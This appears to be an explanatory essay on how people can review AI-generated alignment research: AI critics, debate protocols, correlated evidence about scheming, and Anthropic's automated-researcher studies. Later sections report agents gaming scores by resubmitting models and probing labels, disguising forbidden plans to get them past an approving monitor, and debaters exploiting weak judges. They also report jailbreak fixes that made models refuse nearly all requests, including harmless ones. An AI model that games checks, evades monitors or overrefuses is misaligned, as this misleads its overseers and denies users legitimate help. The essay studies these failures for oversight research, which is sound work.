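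Many AI-written changes have no human reviewer to make up for this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests in popular projects and found that, of those with any recorded review, about 59% were reviewed only by AI agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of the changes only AI agents had commented on, compared with 68% of those only people had commented on. They blame the lower rate on noisy AI comments, but their evidence is weak. They counted a comment as signal only if it contained certain keywords, and maintainers may have spent less time on changes they already considered unpromising.

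### Critics of scientific papers

AI critics that review papers involve a similar trade-off. *PRISM* (2026) reports that the AI system Reviewer2 found 64% of a pooled set of critical flaws, while individual human reviewers found 31%. About 4% of Reviewer2's claimed flaws were invented, compared with 16% for another system, and both rates are lower bounds. Such a pool would omit any flaw that no reviewer found, so true recall could be lower for both human and AI reviewers.

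Several critics together can catch many more errors than one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. To notice an omission, a critic must know what the paper should contain. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate as a laboratory added critics.

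In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They also chose the best human reviewer for each paper. On average, 92% of that reviewer's criticisms were correct, compared with 82–86% for three AI reviewers.

But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to be more significant. For GPT-5.2, 60% of criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while people had no limit. Kim and colleagues treat this limit as a handicap for the AI, but it may also have helped by making the AI leave out minor points.

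About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer raised, and 82% of those criticisms were correct. However, a pair of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for a pair from two people. AI critics can overlap more than people and still find many different flaws, so this is consistent with Litvak's result.

### From code to research proposals

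A reviewer of a research proposal can use a critic in the same way, but often can't check its comments quickly. The reviewer can read the proposal to verify a comment that a planned comparison gives one method more tuning than its rival. But a comment that the effect will disappear in larger models may be impossible to verify until someone builds those models.

The benchmark by Ebadian and colleagues is closer to reviewing AI-generated research than tests on code are. They reconstructed experiment proposals from prominent machine learning papers and had a model introduce one methodological flaw into a copy of each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Other models then had to choose the sounder version of each pair, which was shown to them in both orders. Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 78% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

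When models chose the flawed version, they had often named the flaw in their reasoning but then dismissed it as standard practice or gave more weight to a less important problem. This is nearly the opposite of the gap that Saunders and colleagues found, because these models stated the flaw but did not base their verdict on it. Giving them a separate review of each design, with problems sorted by severity, improved their choices on a harder subset. Writing the criticisms before anyone gives a verdict may therefore help.

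Reviewers of real proposals have no sound version to compare them with. When models scored each version separately, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5, still the best, ranked the sound version higher only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *SoundnessBench* (2026) also found that how models handle obvious flaws is a poor predictor of how they handle ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of a set of sound proposals and only 1% after severe flaws were added, but models were still too lenient towards subtler, naturally occurring flaws. Instructing models to be aggressive made them reject about 64% of the sound proposals on average. Some of those rejections may have been right, but models still rejected 61% of proposals based on papers that conferences had selected for special presentation.

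Human experts do not always agree about such criticisms either. When two scientists rated the same criticism for Kim and colleagues, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check their planted flaws. When these people did not accept a flaw as valid, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse. A research critic's measured comment precision therefore depends partly on who judges the comments.

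Ebadian and colleagues point out that reasoning alone cannot settle some design choices, and that people may have to carry out both versions and compare the results. Critics could reduce this work by proposing a small experiment with each objection. If a critic objects that the file name "scheming_test.py" reveals to the model that it is in a safety test, the reviewer can rename the file and run the test again. If the objection is that the test is weak evidence of how a future model will behave, there may be no experiment that can settle it before the company has to decide.

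## Splitting a judgement into parts and recombining it

A critic can point out what is wrong with a proposal, but the reviewer still has to judge the proposal as a whole. Decomposition replaces that judgement with several smaller ones. An AI system or a person lists the questions the verdict depends on, reviewers answer them, and the answers are combined by a rule or a further judgement. Several scalable oversight methods work this way, including debate and recursive reward modelling.

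### The questions behind one research claim

Suppose an automated alignment researcher reports that a new training method stops models from sabotaging the code they write. It tested the method on a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Whether the claim is true depends on the answers to at least six smaller questions.

| Question | How a reviewer could answer it |
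|---|---|
| Did the code run the experiment that the paper describes? | Read the code with a critic's help, then run it |
| Do the reported figures match the logs? | Recalculate them |
| Is the effect larger than the variation between runs? | Repeat the experiment with new random seeds |
| Did the model realise it was in a test? | Look for giveaways, then judge whether subtler ones remain |
| Does a model trained to sabotage resemble one that starts doing so by itself? | Mostly judgement |
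| Will the method work on the next, more capable model? | Judgement, until somebody trains that model |

The first three questions are crisp, and a reviewer with enough time can settle them. The last two are about as fuzzy as the original claim. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, asking how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the safety of the next model. A wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

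Laboratories can try to improve such judgements by choosing and training judges carefully, or by using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to be insufficient, because human judgement is limited however well people organise it. They still consider decomposition useful if each smaller question is easier to judge correctly than the original. How often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

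Good answers to the small questions may also leave the verdict unclear. Suppose a reviewer is certain that the first three answers are favourable, and gives the other three chances of 90%, 70% and 60%. If those three are independent, the chance that all six are favourable is 38%. But they may be related. For example, if a model organism is a poor stand-in for real sabotage, the method is also less likely to work on the next model. Depending on how the answers are related, the chance that all six are favourable could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

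### Debate

Whoever splits up a claim also decides what the reviewer looks at. A system trained for approval could learn to list questions with reassuring answers and leave out the one that matters. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, an opponent tries to find the weak point. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which is right, and developers use the verdict as the reward signal for training both systems.

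*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large pull request. One system writes the code, and a second looks for flaws and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends its code by tracing the function through that input step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the version in use differs from it. The person judging the debate only has to check which version is in use and doesn't need to understand the whole pull request.

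The theory behind debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require. Suppose a system claims to have carried out a million-step computation correctly. If it made a mistake, an honest opponent challenges a half of the computation that contains an error, then a faulty half of what remains, and so on. After about 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use a structured debate to settle problems far too complex for the judge to work through alone.

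The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the faulty half. It also assumes that the judge answers the final question correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to still disagree about some of the final questions in alignment research. They add that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion must be true if every part is true. Research rarely has this form. For example, six favourable experiments can make a conclusion more likely without proving it.

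### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the flaw. Beth Barnes ran into this problem at OpenAI in experiments where people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Irving, who had hired Barnes, described the experiments in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Barnes fixed several flaws in the procedure but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

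Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example using prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but if the number is the product of two very large primes, finding them can be impractical. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows from the quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one range must contain a factor, but can't tell which. The range the opponent challenges will most likely contain no factors, so the dishonest debater's claim about it will be true.

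In this example the judge could run the quick test too. Research claims seldom come with such a test, so a judge may be unable to tell an obfuscated argument from a long but sound one. Irving thinks any method of scalable oversight could have this problem once AI systems are too capable for people to supervise reliably.

One way to avoid this problem is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024. The debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, so an honest debater never has to guess which part to challenge. For a pull request, they would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up much of the appeal of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the full argument.

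### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 proposal makes the opponent's task easier. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it considers wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part further. At the last level, a person judges a question small enough to answer.

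If the prover correctly names the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of that error, and the estimator loses the same amount. At the last level, the error is the difference between the estimator's probability and the human verdict. At earlier levels, it is the difference between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the parts.

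Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw it cannot locate.

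Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover, even one that uses obfuscated arguments, with computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to all the parts and its argument is stable. In a stable argument, small errors in the parts cannot make the conclusion much less reliable. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

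For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that a majority did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of ten steps fails has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance of failure.

The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Like Leike's rule of discarding whatever reviewers cannot evaluate, this lowers acceptance recall in exchange for higher precision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this trade-off is reasonable when the final judgements are fuzzy, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements.

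The guarantee requires a lot of computation if the claim has many parts at each level. The estimator has to give a probability for every combination of true and false answers, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Going from five parts to ten raises the proved upper limit on the size of its computation by a factor of about 65,000. Each added level also divides the honest prover's guaranteed reward by ρ, which makes a successful debate harder to distinguish from a failed one.

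The main theorem in an early version of the proposal was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. Irving, also a co-author, said in the 2026 interview that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

Most experiments with debate have been simpler than these protocols. Two systems argue for a few rounds in ordinary language, and the judge picks an answer. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, where a single system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most studies, the system is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

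Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from non-experts. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

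| Judge and setting | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but individual judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but their statistical test does not support this. It gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. Consultancy did not help.

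Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often, so a laboratory could treat low-confidence verdicts as unresolved. Adding judges was a less reliable way to improve accuracy. When similar judges discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often. None of the ways of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

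Earlier results suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge does not. In their survey, Carro and colleagues cite experiments where debate beat consultancy because the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence.

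Debate may be useful to reviewers of AI-generated research because they will often know less than the debaters, but its advantage could shrink as the systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the overseen system, but success in all four games declined as the overseen system grew stronger.

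Training debaters to win may also teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy on mathematics by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In a more encouraging experiment, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers intended) than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

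Short debates are a poor test for obfuscated arguments, because three turns of 100 words leave little room for the kind that defeated Barnes's honest debaters. Longer debates may not be a better test yet, because Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, whereas people can argue for hours over dozens of points. Experiments with these models may therefore understate both how much long debates could help and how badly they could go wrong.

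### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, while the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky expected aligning superhuman systems to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

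A theorem about debate could not settle this dispute, because even if a protocol works in theory, a company would still have to choose it, pay for it and make sure its assumptions hold. Irving himself told 80,000 Hours that no current methods definitely work at scale, and that methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He thought companies racing one another would find it hard to adopt such methods, and said the time to slow down was now.

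Irving is more hopeful about finding out which methods fail. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, plans to use mathematical models and small experiments to study obstacles such as obfuscated arguments, then tell AI companies which algorithms still work despite them. He thinks this is necessary because none of the companies' current evidence comes from superhuman systems, and he expects behaviour to change when systems surpass human level. He and Yudkowsky agree that current methods are inadequate, or at least unproven, but disagree about whether existing institutions can find and adopt better ones.

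### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

Even if reviewers judge every part correctly, somebody has to combine their judgements into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues treat this assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aims. The assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of models with an estimated risk of 1% are scheming. If the next model will also do safety research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

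Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that an AI system behaves like one of the characters it learned to imitate in training. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could mislead in the same direction, even if every experiment was sound and every paper reported its uncertainty accurately.

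Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that, before reading the papers, an assessor thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each paper has a 0.9 probability of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming, so one favourable paper triples the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

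Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that the papers would then come out favourable with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming. The probability that all ten are favourable is

- if the model is safe: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349
- if the model is scheming: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035

Ten favourable papers are now only about ten times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. The probability of scheming is therefore about 1 in 11, more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

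| Favourable papers | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 11 |

A reviewer of one paper might reasonably pay little attention to the assumption, since it hardly changes the result. After ten papers, the chance that the assumption is false accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk, and ten more papers would barely reduce that risk. A laboratory would gain much more from testing the assumption. If a test reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100.

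Ten favourable results raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because a paper is more likely to be favourable if its method cannot detect scheming.

Some dependencies between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model. Others do not show up when a reviewer compares papers two at a time. If someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but those two together determine the third. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a model learned gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

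### Mapping dependencies and condensing research

One response is to map the dependencies before combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for safety cases in 2020. Each network is a diagram with a node for each claim, assumption or result, and arrows from each node to the ones it influences. People attach probabilities to the nodes, and a program calculates what the evidence implies. In the example, the shared assumption would have arrows to all ten papers, and the program would give 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 59,000.

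But somebody has to notice the assumption before adding it to the diagram, and estimating the chance that it is false is also a fuzzy task. An assessor who says 1% instead of 10% will report about a ninth of the risk. AI critics could search the papers for unstated assumptions, although a critic with the same training as the authors may fail to notice the assumptions they share.

Prover-estimator debate can represent some of these dependencies because the estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of answers. The conclusions of ten papers can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but 40 papers have about a trillion. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing scalable oversight protocols do not handle correlated evidence well enough to evaluate overall safety assessments.

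Using fewer papers would make the dependencies simpler. An AI agent could select the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest "compactification", in which an agent periodically writes a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work, so people have only a few papers to check. A separate agent reads only the new outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The first agent scores higher when the predictions are better, and developers can train it to improve that score.

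The score measures how well the new papers preserve the old conclusions, whether or not they are true. If all ten original papers rely on a false theory, a condensed version that relies on it too can still get a perfect score. Condensing might make the theory easier for a reviewer to notice and question, but the new papers can score well without mentioning it, because the agent making the predictions may assume it without being told.

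Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing directly whether AI agents can combine related evidence, by having them predict sets of correlated events. Before relying on an agent to combine evidence about a new model, a laboratory could then measure how overconfident the agent is when many of its predictions depend on the same assumption.

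## Hidden tests, written records and machine-checked proofs

Besides using critics and debates to help a reviewer reach a judgement, researchers can organise the work so that the reviewer has fewer judgements to make. If agents cannot see or alter the test of whether a method works, a reviewer who trusts the test doesn't have to predict from a proposal whether the method is any good. Anthropic relied on such tests in two 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof.

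### Nine agents and one score

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Leike was one of the co-authors. The strong model had about eight times as many parameters as its teacher, and had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was

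performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000. Each agent chose its own experiments in its own isolated computing environment and shared findings and code with the others. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned only a score.

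With a score like this, nobody has to choose between proposals in advance, which both people and models found very hard in TASTE. This seems to have mattered here, because the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail and that a human reviewer screening proposals might well have rejected.

People still influenced the search. When each agent was given a different, loosely described research direction, the agents improved faster and ended with a higher score than agents left to choose for themselves, which soon converged on a few approaches.

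### How the agents gamed the score

The server accepted unlimited submissions, and the agents exploited this. One trick was to train a model with many random seeds, keep the luckiest result and use it to train the next generation. Another was to find correct labels by changing only one test answer and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

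The team had also prepared tasks in which the strong model judged solutions to mathematics and programming problems. In these tasks, the agents found ways to do without the weak teacher. For mathematics problems, they could favour the most frequent answer, which was often correct. For programming problems, they wrote tests and ran the solutions, or grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups tended to be right.

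Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They had set aside different or harder problems to expose methods that worked only on familiar data, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those problems too. The scores alone could not have exposed these methods, so people had to look at how they worked. They could do this partly because the system kept the agents' findings and code outside the agents' own environments, and partly because the methods were still understandable. Wen and colleagues report that checking a method took them far less time than inventing it would have. When they patched the tasks, the agents found new tricks, so the team ran the search only on the chat data and kept mathematics and programming for testing its results.

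The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents had used the same test set so often that it no longer measured performance on unseen data. The results on the other two tasks are better evidence. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, compared with around 0.2 for most of the older methods. The researchers could adjust the method's settings for each task but not the method itself. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse on code.

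The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. This method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, was not the agents' best, so the trial doesn't show much about how the best one would do. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not found a good way to get the model's own preferences, which the method needs. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

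### Ten alignment failures and a hidden benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). The latest revision has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

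Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small open model with it, and send the model to a separate program for scoring. On each of three to five public benchmarks, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

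The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the test questions. Each of the ten failures also had an unscored benchmark that used a different kind of data. This benchmark was completely hidden from the agents, and the operating system blocked access to its files. On the scored benchmarks, the agents' methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

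Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise for only one benchmark. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark used for scoring. On two other benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%, respectively. For jailbreaks, some of the highest scores came from models that refused almost everything. One complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The evaluation rejected such methods only because it included a separate check for excessive refusal.

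#### What the tests could still miss

High leaderboard scores were also less informative than they appeared. Chen and colleagues took four deception methods from different parts of the ranking and tested them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst of it from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so a reviewer has little reason for now to think that the winner is safer than a middling method. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for this result, such as a limit on what the small models could learn, but four methods are too few to decide between them.

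Part of the problem is that the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, so if each answer is either right or wrong, a score has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. With that error, the top score among 150 equally good methods would on average be about nine points too high, if their errors were independent. A hidden benchmark avoids this only if nobody uses it to pick the winner. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models and with Petri, and relied on Petri as a test that had played no part in selecting those methods.

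In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve how an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, scored on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. Sonnet 5 created training data for the model and tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the Petri results for the small models.

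A check for lost abilities was also fairly loose. It rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Even so, instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check passed these because its sample was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### Papers frozen before the results

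The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. Before training each one, the agent had to write a short paper giving the reasoning, related work, data and settings. The system locked the paper and later published it with the result, so the agent could not invent a new explanation to fit what it had found. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason.

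Two AI monitors then checked each method before it ran. One read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or on text from a stronger model. The other compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the work. If the agent edited the code afterwards, the new version needed approval again.

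A reviewer can therefore read a few pages and have some assurance that they describe the experiment that took place. That assurance depends on the monitor that read the code, which was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote it, so both may miss the same problems. Freezing a paper also doesn't show readers that it was selected as the best of about 150, so the record has to include the failures too.

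After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved proposals. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

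### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the team implemented and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues report that the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do this.

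They do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not improve them, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and the recruited researchers may not have been the strongest in the field.

The headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference further. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of the human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The central idea of both was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would if asked plainly.

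Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Five agents that started from five different human ideas about jailbreaks tried a wider range of approaches at first than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and their final scores were no better. Varied starting points did help in the April result, so it is still unclear how much agents gain from human direction.

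The first version of the August paper argued that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because benchmark scores, rather than fallible people, determine whether a fix works. But the team relied on its own fallible judgement to choose the benchmarks. Before accepting each one, it inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. This is a good use of reviewers' time because one inspection serves every method the benchmark later scores, though a mistake in the inspection would also affect all of those scores.

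### What a proof checker settles

An author can write a theorem and its proof in a computer-readable language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the definitions and the axioms. Unlike a hidden test, this check does not depend on a sample of questions. Unless the program has a bug, it will reject any proof with a gap, whether the author was careless or dishonest. A reviewer can then skip the proof, which may be hundreds of pages long, and read only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

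Formal statements still need careful reading, because they can differ from what their author meant. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because the result has to be a natural number too. A theorem that contains n − 3 may therefore be about the wrong quantity when n is less than 3. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. If no encryption scheme has a certain set of properties, anyone can prove that all schemes with those properties are secure.

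A correctly stated theorem may still not matter. A proof checker would have accepted the many solutions in Feng and colleagues' test that were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask.

### Anthropic's lattice cryptography results

Results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 show how much work can remain after a computer has checked the proofs, in this case using Lean. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced the results. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers depends on lattice problems that are easy with a secret key and very hard without one.

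The main result is a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. Two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use such lattices. The theorem does not show whether the algorithm could break these standards, which people who rely on them needed to know.

#### Who reviewed what

On 16 November, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Two weeks later, the group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the two standards, and that those earlier attacks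 were already far from practical.

The theorem describes how the running time grows as the lattices get larger. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the running time is n^O(log n), leaving out some smaller factors. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But the bound doesn't specify the constant that multiplies log n in the exponent, and that constant greatly affects the running time. For n = 256, the size that both standards use, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64, which is small for cryptography. If the exponent is 16 times larger, which the theorem also allows, the result is 2^1024.

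CIRG therefore had to estimate how many operations the attack would actually need. Its members used AI models to help them optimise the attack and make the estimate. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. The group also pointed out that the standards reach higher security levels by adding components while n stays at 256, so the theorem's improvement does not directly apply to them.

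CIRG's statement does not name any members, mention Lean or identify who compared the formal theorems with the claims in the papers. The formal version of a result like this has to define a quantum algorithm, its running time and the lattice problem, and an error in any of these definitions could make the theorem weaker than the paper's claim. The public record therefore contains a detailed review of what the attack means in practice, but not of whether the formal statements match the papers.

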